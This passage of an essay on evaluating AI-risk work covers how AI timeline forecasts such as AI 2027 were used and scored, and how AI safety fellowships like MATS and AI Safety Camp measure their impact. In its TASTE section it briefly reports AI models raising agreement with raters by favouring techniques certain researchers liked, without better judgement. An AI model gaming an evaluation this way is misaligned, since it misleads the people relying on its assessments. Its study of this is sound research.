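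The hearing also shows that a forecast that powerful AI is close can support either caution or speed, and may encourage racing. Clark used the short timetable to argue for safety testing and export controls. According to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), he also told members that the industry needs 50 gigawatts of power by 2027, and Representative Ritchie Torres called for pursuing AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

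Advocates can also use a forecast to support a policy they already wanted. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* used predictions about that year to argue for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. The group had already recommended those audits to the Trump administration, so the predictions did not determine what it asked for, though they may have made its case more persuasive.

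The British government has left a clearer record of use. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the office that advises ministers on science, reports that officials across government had widely used the office's 2023 scenarios and regularly asked for them. The office updated the scenarios because AI and geopolitics had changed so much. This is an official statement of demand, but it comes from the office that wrote the scenarios and doesn't name a decision that they changed.

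The evidence on careers is mostly anecdotal. FRI's chief executive noted that 80,000 Hours uses forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive in its career advice, so some of its readers have presumably changed their plans. Supporters also value forecasting as a way to find talent. One former top trader on Manifold went on to study how much AI speeds up programmers, and a lawyer said a strong record on Metaculus led to an opening at the research group Epoch AI. The critic suspected a selection effect, since good forecasters may be good at many things and might have found such work anyway.

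### How accurate the forecasts were

Forecasters have a much better public record of their accuracy than of their influence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd sits on FRI's expert panel and included his own forecasts, some of which were badly wrong:

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
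|---|---|---|
| Todd, best score on the FrontierMath benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, best score on the LiveCodeBench Pro programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
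| AI researchers surveyed in 2024, AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks readers would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised within 6 months to take 6 to 18 months.

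Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress depends partly on which forecasts he chose. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey that asked about a single year, and found that the typical forecast was close on most benchmarks. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median prediction was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far.

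*AI 2027* has held up well by these standards. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026) estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. They were grading their own work, and some of the predictions are hard to grade. For instance, when the AI Futures Project reviewed its predictions for 2025, the team's estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers at the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start. They still thought there had been significant progress, which implies that the original estimate was too high.

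In November, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they call for an urgent pause or a much slower pace.

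The evidence that supported the scenario also counted against the group's more careful mathematical model. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of the model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

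### When accuracy matters

The usefulness of a more accurate forecast date depends on the decision the reader faces. Consider a student deciding in 2026 whether to start a five-year doctorate on AI policy. If the forecast date for AI that outperforms human researchers moves from 2028 to 2027, the student would still finish well after it, so the change probably shouldn't affect the decision. It could matter a lot to a funder choosing between a six-month campaign and an eighteen-month one.

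A scenario can be useful even if its dates are wrong. In a podcast for Lawfare, Kokotajlo argued that many plans for dealing with AI prove unworkable once somebody works through what would happen if people tried them. A ministry could use *AI 2027* in this way and find that nobody has the authority to inspect a data centre, a gap worth fixing whether the crisis came in 2027 or 2037. His team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, so its value depends mainly on whether the deal could work.

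An accurate forecast isn't necessarily useful. Someone who predicted this year's FrontierMath score exactly would have been more accurate than Todd, but a regulator would still have to decide what a high math score implies about the danger.

### If a famous forecast is wrong

Suppose *AI 2027* turns out to be far too early and AI doesn't surpass human researchers until 2035. Before the November update, the critic of forecasting expected something like this. The critic cited the scenario's prediction that by June 2027 most human staff at the leading AI company would have nothing useful to contribute, and thought people who worry about AI would end up looking like the boy who cried wolf. One of the scenario's authors was also worried, but guessed that many readers would still give the team some credit if the prediction came true in 2030 instead.

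In the safeguard example, officials who buy the safeguard because of a false warning waste 10. If they then trust warnings less and are 20 percentage points less likely to buy it next time, and the next danger is real, they lose another 18 on average, because buying would have saved them 90. Most of the harm from a false alarm may therefore come years later, when people have stopped thinking about the original forecast.

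An error in the opposite direction can do more harm. The researchers surveyed in 2024 expected AI to need about thirty years to solve a major open problem in mathematics. A government that postponed its preparations because of such forecasts would have saved the cost of a safeguard but risked a loss ten times as large. Few people would have blamed the researchers, because forecasts that lead to inaction rarely attract much attention.

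A warning isn't wrong just because the danger fails to appear. An official who pays for protection against a danger with a 20% chance of occurring will usually not need it, but will still have made the right choice. The AI 2027 forecasters never put all their confidence in one year. Todd explains that 2027 was closer to their single most likely date than to their median. In August 2026 one of them, Eli Lifland, gave an 80% range of June 2027 to October 2070 for the automation of coding. Many readers will still judge the forecast by the year in its title, which is much easier to remember than such a range.

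The damage from a wrong date also depends on how readers acted on it. A law that makes companies report serious AI incidents would still be useful if the danger came eight years late, but a foundation that had spent its whole endowment by 2028 would have nothing left for 2035. To judge whether *AI 2027* did good, an evaluator could ask a sample of its readers what they changed because of it and whether they would regret the change if the date were wrong.

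## Surveys of careers and expert ratings of research

People who run and fund AI safety training programmes ask participants what they did differently because of the programme, whereas forecasters seldom ask their readers this about a forecast. Several hundred participants have answered. Their answers matter because a fellowship achieves little if its fellows would have done the same work just as soon and just as well without it.

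### The multiplier argument

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving sets out the usual argument for field-building. Suppose a researcher can spend a short time either working on AI safety directly or persuading an equally able friend to work on it for the rest of their career. Persuading the friend adds almost a whole career, so it nearly doubles the researcher's lifetime effect. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI.

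Bergal writes that the argument depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability. It also depends on how much time is left. Suppose the researcher gives up a year of work to recruit someone who would otherwise never have joined, and who starts when the year is over:

| Years in which work on AI risk can still help | Years of work the recruit adds | Chance of success needed to break even |
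|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |

In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one person replied to this worry that people, even some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. That would not help much if only two years remain, rather than five. One sceptic expected about half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year to be permanently worse at research than AI systems. Someone else answered that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI. If so, an evaluator who counts papers would miss most of the field's impact.

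The argument also leaves out what the recruit would have done instead. Another commenter asked why someone who has spent ten years feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. Someone replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk, but that doesn't show what public health lost when they left.

Bergal thinks many of the people whom organisations such as METR, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring could found or help start a field-building organisation, and would do more good that way. She admits that she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work, so for this claim she relies on her own intuition and that of colleagues and grantees. Her data are only about whether field-builders can change careers.

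### What 329 people named

In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each respondent listed, without prompts, the four most important influences on their career. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing was named by 11%. In all, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

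These shares are evidence against the idea that careers are too haphazard for anyone to influence on purpose. But Bergal warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have made them think of programmes that Coefficient Giving funds. The answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

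The survey also started from people who had entered the field or were close to it, so it has the same weakness as the historical studies of weapons and medicine that started from successes. It leaves out students who went to a few meetings of a university group and then went into other careers. Eighty-two respondents named such a group. That would be about one member in 12 if the groups had 1,000 members between them, or about one in 240 if they had 20,000. A funder deciding whether to pay for another group needs to know which ratio is closer to the truth.

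People may name influences on their careers that weren't necessary. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about a novel he read at 14, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. He had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. Something on his list probably changed his career, but it may be that no single item was necessary. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that she took AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier because of friends at Oxford. A survey that asks for the top four influences would record an influence like that in the same way as one that completely changed someone's career.

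### Following the alumni of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to assess its impact. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the report, disclose that Arb's directors, including Yagudin, are alumni of the camp, though Holton investigated independently.

Holton and Yagudin first surveyed the camp's participants, but only 24 replied, about 10% of the total. Four called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer, Holton and Yagudin also looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended three of the online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something afterwards, apart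 from their camp project. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly changed direction.

Eight out of 101 is 7.9%, and Holton put the true rate at 5–10% with 70% confidence. Sampling error alone would justify a range about that wide, so the estimate doesn't account for possible errors in identifying the eight. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, a grant that pays someone to learn AI safety full time costs about $53,000 a year.

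On a much more pessimistic reading of the same evidence, the camp converted only the four people who called it pivotal and none of those who skipped the survey. The conversion rate is then 1.6%, and each new researcher costs between $37,500 and $187,500.

Holton had expected nearly all participants to be heading into AI safety already, so the clear examples Holton found of people who changed course carry some weight. But Holton and Yagudin didn't track similar people who hadn't attended the camp. As they point out, participants were already interested in AI safety, and some of those who began publishing afterwards might have done so anyway.

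Putting a value on a new researcher is even harder. In the discussion of the report, a first attempt estimated 333 quality-adjusted years of research per $1 million. Someone pointed out that the estimates it was meant to match discounted future work by 20% a year and counted a research engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Adjusting for both lowered the figure to about 75, and a three-year delay before the new researchers started would halve that. All of these figures depend on an assumption that Holton and Yagudin list, that more AI safety research is good.

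### What MATS alumni report

The best-known alumni survey comes from the MATS fellowship. In 2024, 72 people responded, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the respondents, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, whether in a job, in an internship or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't respond were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

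The survey's main evidence about MATS's counterfactual effect is that 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This result is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" can cover almost any likelihood. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which takes much less work than a journal article. A few alumni described drawbacks. One said that time at MATS had replaced time spent learning to code, and another said that the experience was slightly negative and had slowed their involvement in the field.

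Thirty percent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Critics see this as a sign of a selection effect, since people keen enough to work unpaid would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but someone very keen to do alignment research could still fail to find a mentor and give up. The 30% figure shows that these people valued the programme, but not what they would have done without it.

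MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people responded. In the fourth to seventh cohorts, 64–100% of respondents had published something since the programme, compared with 33–40% in the most recent cohorts, which had had less time. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The survey results can't be used as placement rates, because the share working at AI safety organisations is 50–80% or more in the text but 83–100% in every cohort in the table.

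The 2025 survey does give a better idea of how alumni think MATS helped:

| How MATS helped | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |

MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skills. Together they get more mentions than skills, although skills are the most common single answer. The difference is important when estimating the programme's effect on risk, because better skills can help a fellow do better research, whereas a better CV may only help them beat another applicant who would have done the job equally well.

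### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited the public evidence from 17 talent programmes, including MATS and AI Safety Camp. By the auditor's estimate, funders had spent at least $70 million on such programmes. The auditor looked for some basic signs of rigour:

| What a programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
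| A comparison group of any kind, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside its main figure | 2 |

Some of the best-funded programmes had published the least. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses and has raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define an impactful role or explain how it had counted them. AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest programmes, was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. A MATS organiser said this was because the camp was struggling to raise money and needed the evidence, while richer programmes didn't need it.

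The same organiser said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the findings. So the funder may know much more than the public does. Specialists may also be better than a general evaluator at judging whether a fellow's work matters. But outsiders can't check the methods, and other programmes can't learn from the results.

The auditor's main complaint was that a placement rate doesn't show whether the person would have found such work anyway, or whether somebody else would have filled the job equally well. Suppose 60 of a programme's 100 alumni now work in AI safety, but 45 of them would have done so without the programme. If the employers of 12 of the other 15 had another candidate who was about as good, the programme made a large difference to only three jobs, though it could still advertise a 60% placement rate.

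Even this calculation is too simple, because the field's growth also depends on what the 12 unsuccessful candidates do next. The field has still grown by 15 people if they take other jobs in AI safety, but by only three if they return to ordinary software companies. To find out, a programme would have to ask employers and track the runners-up, which none of the 17 programmes had reported doing. The closest evidence the auditor found was a statement by 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. This is useful, but it doesn't show whom the employer would have found instead.

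Whether someone else would have filled the job matters most where applicants are plentiful. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, but she thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If she is right, junior researchers are the hires employers could most easily have replaced.

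Soon after the audit, ML4Good, which runs training camps and was not among the 17, published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. It said the audit had prompted it to do so. It also plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### Speed, screening and new organisations

Programmes have reasonable answers to some of this. MATS says its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety faster, and that many of them would have arrived eventually. If it brings 100 people into the field six months early, it adds 50 years of work, as much as recruiting ten people who would never otherwise have joined and who each stay for five years. If the important years are close, bringing people in early is worth more and recruiting new people is worth less.

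The 2024 survey only modestly supports this answer. Ten percent of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Alumni who thought a paper would never have existed without MATS may not have reported that it came sooner, and publications are a poor measure of how soon someone becomes a good researcher. If speed is the main benefit, a survey should ask alumni when they would otherwise have started their jobs.

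Fellowships also screen candidates for employers, a benefit that placement rates don't measure. Employers with little time for recruitment can treat a place on a competitive fellowship as a sign of quality, as they would a degree from a famous university. The auditor accepted this and suggested asking hiring managers what they would otherwise have spent to find the same person. But if screening is most of the benefit, funders might get it more cheaply from a good entrance test than from months of mentoring and stipends.

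Some alumni create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo would not exist without MATS, where he developed its research plans and found its first staff. If he is right, MATS's effect can't be judged by asking who else would have filled his job, because the job would not have existed. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organisation, makes the weaker claim that its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

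Several programmes can also take credit for the same person's career. One researcher who commented on Holton and Yagudin's report had gone through AI Safety Camp, an online course and two rounds of MATS before getting a grant for independent research.

### When experts rate research

A funder that knew exactly how many researchers each programme had added would still need to know whether their research was any good. Holton and Yagudin chose not to judge the quality of the research because they found it too difficult. The usual alternative is to ask experts, so it matters how much experts agree.

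Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this for proposals in technical AI safety. They wanted to test whether AI models could judge research, and first needed human judgements to compare them with. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety then scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. After scoring alone, they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair:

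| Preferences compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 53% | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. Discussion helped only when researchers were very confident, which was in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that experts agree on 77% of these. This is a sensible way to build a test, but a grantmaker also has to decide about the other pairs, and the figure of about 50% is more relevant to those.

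More time would probably have resolved some of the disagreement. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them didn't know about earlier work. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. More time might help less with the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% in which researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

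### Agreement, accuracy and risk

Low agreement limits how accurate experts can be on average. If one proposal in each pair really is better, one of the two researchers is wrong whenever they disagree, so if they disagree 47% of the time, their average accuracy can't be higher than 76.5%. High agreement doesn't show that experts are accurate, because two people who agree can both be mistaken. With 77% agreement, average accuracy could be anything from 11.5% to 88.5%. The bottom of that range is hard to believe of competent researchers, but the agreement figure alone doesn't rule it out.

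Even if the ratings accurately measured a proposal's quality, they would not show its effect on risk. Under the scoring guide, researchers were to compare each proposal with what a typical language model or a full-time AI safety researcher might produce. A proposal can be highly professional and still make no difference to the chance of catastrophe. Specialists disagree, for instance, about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots with people's ratings, has been good or bad for AI safety. Two of them could agree that a plan to improve it was excellent but disagree about whether anyone should carry it out.

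Experts may also agree because they learned from the same people. Baig and colleagues recruited their ten researchers through MATS and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and Coefficient Giving funds both. If a fellowship teaches its fellows what good research looks like, high ratings from its alumni are partly a sign that the teaching worked. A funder that wanted an independent check on the fellowship would have to ask people outside these programmes, perhaps those who build AI systems or write rules for them and would need to use the results.

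Ratings of indirect research would probably be even less reliable. The study covered only proposals for experiments. For a policy report, raters would also have to guess whether an official will read it, what the official will do, and whether that will help.

AI models can't yet replace the human raters. Claude Fable 5 matched the human preferences 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort but only 48% at low effort, so more reasoning seems to have helped. The other models did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, differences of a few percentage points mean little. A low score also shows only that a model failed to predict these particular researchers' preferences. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier preferences, the models often looked for techniques that certain researchers liked, which could raise agreement without improving the models' judgement.

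An expert's ratings can also change over time. One senior researcher compared earlier and later impressions of how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers were. The average rating rose by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. Individual ratings changed much more, and the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points. If the changes followed a normal distribution, nearly half of the ratings changed by more than a point. The two juniors who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

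This is one person's opinion of 60 people, and the later ratings are also opinions, so objective outcomes would be a better check. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* links fellows' applications to their later papers, though MATS expected a weak relationship because mentors, projects and later opportunities also affect who publishes. Unreliable ratings make selection harder, but they can help an evaluator, because if a panel can barely tell the last person it accepts from the first it rejects, the two make a fairly good comparison.

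## Comparison groups and randomised experiments

The evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026 also proposed a way to measure their effect. Each programme scores its applicants and admits those above a cutoff. Eighteen months after the decision, an evaluator could compare how many applicants just above and just below the cutoff work full time on AI safety. If the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, any large difference between them probably comes from the programme.

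### The jump at the threshold

Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The evaluator plots applicants' outcomes against their scores and looks for a jump at the cut-off. Suppose a programme admits everyone with at least 70 points. Eighteen months later, 30% of the applicants who scored 60 are doing safety work, and the share rises steadily to 40% just below the cut-off. It is 55% just above the cut-off and rises to 65% at 80 points. Overall, 60% of the admitted group and 35% of the rejected group do safety work, a difference of 25 percentage points. But applicants with higher scores do better on both sides of the cut-off, so only the jump of 15 percentage points at the cut-off is evidence of what the programme does.

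That jump is the effect on people at the threshold. The auditor thinks this estimate would help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but would be less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist. An organiser at ML4Good said its camps of about 15 people are mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison of people ranked around 15th would leave out those three.

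The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to find safety jobs without help, so a programme may make the most difference to borderline applicants. That seems plausible for who gets a safety job, but most of the programme's value could still come from the strongest applicants. If a programme raises a borderline fellow's chance of doing safety work by 20 percentage points and the best fellow's by 2, but the best fellow's work is worth fifty times as much, the programme does five times as much good through the best fellow.

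The design also works poorly if the score doesn't decide who gets in. At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows, so one applicant may lose a place to another with a lower score. Someone who had managed technical hiring described a panel whose members disagreed about what makes a strong candidate, though this didn't show in the final scores. Programmes could check for such disagreement by comparing two assessors' scores for the same application.

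Rejected applicants can also join a different fellowship. Comparing them with accepted applicants then measures how much better one programme is than the other, and that difference may be close to zero even if both are excellent.

### How many people it takes

For a simple comparison of two groups, a standard approximation is

**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,**

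where p₁ and p₂ are the shares doing safety work without and with the programme. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

| Rise to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 40% to 45% | 1,530 |
| From 40% to 55% | 170 |
| From 40% to 65% | 59 |

With 60 people in each group, a study has only a 38% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55%. The observed difference would have to be about 18 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would exaggerate a true effect of 15 points. Someone who initially thought the programme was 50% likely to have this effect should lower that probability only to 39% after a non-significant result.

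A regression discontinuity needs more people than these figures suggest. If scores are spread evenly across the range and the evaluator fits a straight line on each side of the cutoff, it needs about four times as many, or 680 per side.

No single programme has nearly enough people near the line. By the auditor's figures, MATS has 60 fellows in a cohort, the training programme ARENA has 30 and LASR Labs has 12 to 16, and only some of them were near the line. The auditor therefore proposes pooling applicants from many programmes. If 17 programmes each contributed the ten people just above the line and the ten just below, one round of admissions would provide 170 people per group, enough for the simple comparison. That comparison is reasonable if scores this close to the line barely predict people's prospects.

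The disadvantage of pooling is that it gives only an average effect. If half the programmes raised the share of people doing safety work by 30 percentage points and the other half had no effect, the pooled estimate would be 15 points, and a funder could not tell which programmes had worked.

### The argument over a lottery

In the discussion of the audit, a commenter with a background in global health wanted MATS to go further and hold a lottery among its best applicants for one round. Random selection would make the groups comparable, so 170 people in each would be enough. The results would also cover everyone in the lottery, including people well above the usual admission cutoff.

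MATS's director objected that AI may match human abilities within only a few years, so every cohort counts. Weaker fellows would waste the time of the best mentors, who volunteer and want to work only with the strongest applicants. These mentors are also scarcer than good fellows. The results would also come slowly, since new organisations, senior jobs and important research typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme.

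A trial that began with admissions in January 2027 and followed people for eighteen months would have results in mid-2028. By then, much of the time the director expects to have left could be gone. The commenter thought that measuring whether people's careers advanced faster could take three to five years.

A smaller lottery would be easier on mentors but much slower. If MATS filled most places as usual and the last 20 by lottery from 40 borderline applicants, it would need nine rounds to reach 170 people in each group. Even a lottery for a whole cohort of 100, with 100 people left out, would have only 57% power to detect a 15-point rise.

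Others worried that a lottery would be unfair, because a strong applicant could lose an important opportunity by chance. One person replied that the ranking of good applicants is mostly noise, and that programmes could explain the lottery in advance and give those not selected a certificate saying they had qualified.

The auditor's own proposal avoids most of these objections because it can use past applicants. Nobody loses a place, no mentor has to take an unwanted fellow, and the eighteen months have already passed for anyone who got a decision before June 2025. LinkedIn and conference proceedings show much of what applicants did next. But applicants supplied their data for a different purpose, so programmes would need their consent or a legal assessment before using it.

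The commenter from global health supported this version but considered it weaker evidence, partly because a programme could analyse the data privately and publish the results only if they were favourable. To prevent that, programmes could publish their definition of success and planned analysis before anyone sees the data, and have the careers classified by someone who doesn't know which applicants got in.

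Measurement costs little compared with the grants. This answers another objection, that programmes should just improve what they do and stop worrying about whether it works. Kairos, one of the audited organisations, had just raised $50 million on the strength of what the auditor calls a self-described "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. The director's case against randomising the best applicants is fairly strong, but it is little reason for MATS to leave its old application scores unused.

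### Grants, a conference and careers advice

The Netherlands has a programme of grants for recent PhDs that is well suited to this method, because it funds everyone above a strict threshold. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers:

| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
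| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later funding than the narrow losers, in addition to the original €250,000. Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the threshold. If AI safety fellowships also advance careers without measurably improving research, a study that counts jobs would still show a large benefit.

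The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. When other researchers repeated the comparison across 14 programmes in Europe and North America, 26% of all early winners later won funding, compared with 15% of all early losers. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore seems to come from existing differences between winners and losers. Programmes that compare their alumni with everyone they rejected will probably exaggerate their own effect in a similar way.

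Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) studied an effective altruism conference in Australia that they had helped organise. They surveyed 78 people, about half of them attendees and the rest non-attendees, mostly from the conference's mailing list. Attendees answered the first survey before the conference and non-attendees shortly afterwards, and both groups answered again about six months later. Fodor and Tidmarsh then compared how much each group had changed, using a difference-in-differences design. Of 20 measures, including friendships, volunteering and views on causes, only donations changed by significantly different amounts in the two groups. Attendees gave 43 Australian dollars more than before and non-attendees gave 1,263 less, a difference of 1,306.

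The conference probably did not cause that. The survey asked about the past six months, so people who donate once a year, before the Australian tax year ends in June, appeared to have stopped giving. The two groups also differed from the start. Attendees reported an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, and the others reported 4.9.

The study is good evidence against a large change in the typical attendee, but not against smaller changes. A commenter estimated that it had a 23% chance of detecting a change equivalent to one person in five moving up a step on a survey scale, and would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. The team that supports these conferences replied that much of the conferences' value comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator, and a survey of 38 attendees could easily miss them.

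A charity has already randomised access to careers advice. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find effective work for animals, ran one trial of hour-long advice calls and another of a nine-week online course. About half the applicants to each received an apology instead of a place:

| | Advice call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Offered a place | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least 10% of the course; 42 finished it |

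Six months after applying, the share of people who said they had found a new role that could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher among those offered a call than in the control group. People offered the course reported more changes to their career plans. But the control group was less likely to answer the follow-up survey, so the respondents may not have been comparable. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of about the same size, but none was statistically significant.

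The charity also checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which didn't require them to answer a survey. It found the results promising but acknowledged that judging the roles was subjective and the follow-up was short. The LinkedIn check is the part of the study most worth copying for AI safety, because it would take little work to repeat years later.

A trial can show that people changed jobs without showing how much good the change did. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) later went back to interviewing course participants who had found relevant jobs. It estimated that the course had done as much good as making five top candidates "materialize out of nowhere" and take average jobs in the field. That estimate is easier to compare with a budget than a survey score is, but it again depends on judgements about what each person would have done without the course.

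### Telling mayors about research

Experiments can also test whether research changes officials' decisions. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a Brazilian association of municipalities. Of the 1,818 mayors from small and medium-sized towns who were due to attend its convention, they randomly chose 881 and invited them to a 45-minute session about trials of tax reminder letters. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

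Younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend, so comparing attendees with everyone else would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then adjusted for the share who came. They estimated that attending raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the control group. The invitation alone therefore changed policy in about 4% of the towns. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of attending is wide, from roughly zero to 21 points.

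This is some of the best evidence that telling politicians about research can change what governments do. It is less clear whether the research itself persuaded them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters exist, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. A third group of mayors who heard the recommendation without the evidence would have helped separate these explanations.

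The researchers also chose a policy that was easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and they bring in money that mayors want. A rule that delays the release of a profitable AI model has none of these advantages, so 10 points is probably too optimistic for most AI policy research.

### How officials weigh a study

Officials who listen to research can still misread it. In Hjort and colleagues' other experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and could then buy the result of a real study. On average, they were willing to pay about $36 from a budget the researchers gave them. After seeing a result, 28% didn't change their estimate and 15% moved it in the wrong direction, though rounding may explain some of this.

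A standard model of learning gives a benchmark for how far an estimate should move:

**new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate),**

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of its variance and the study's. Suppose an official thinks a safeguard prevents 20% of incidents, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a study finds that it prevents 50%. If the study's standard error is also 10 points, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 35%. If the standard error is 30 points, k is only 0.1 and the estimate should rise to 23%.

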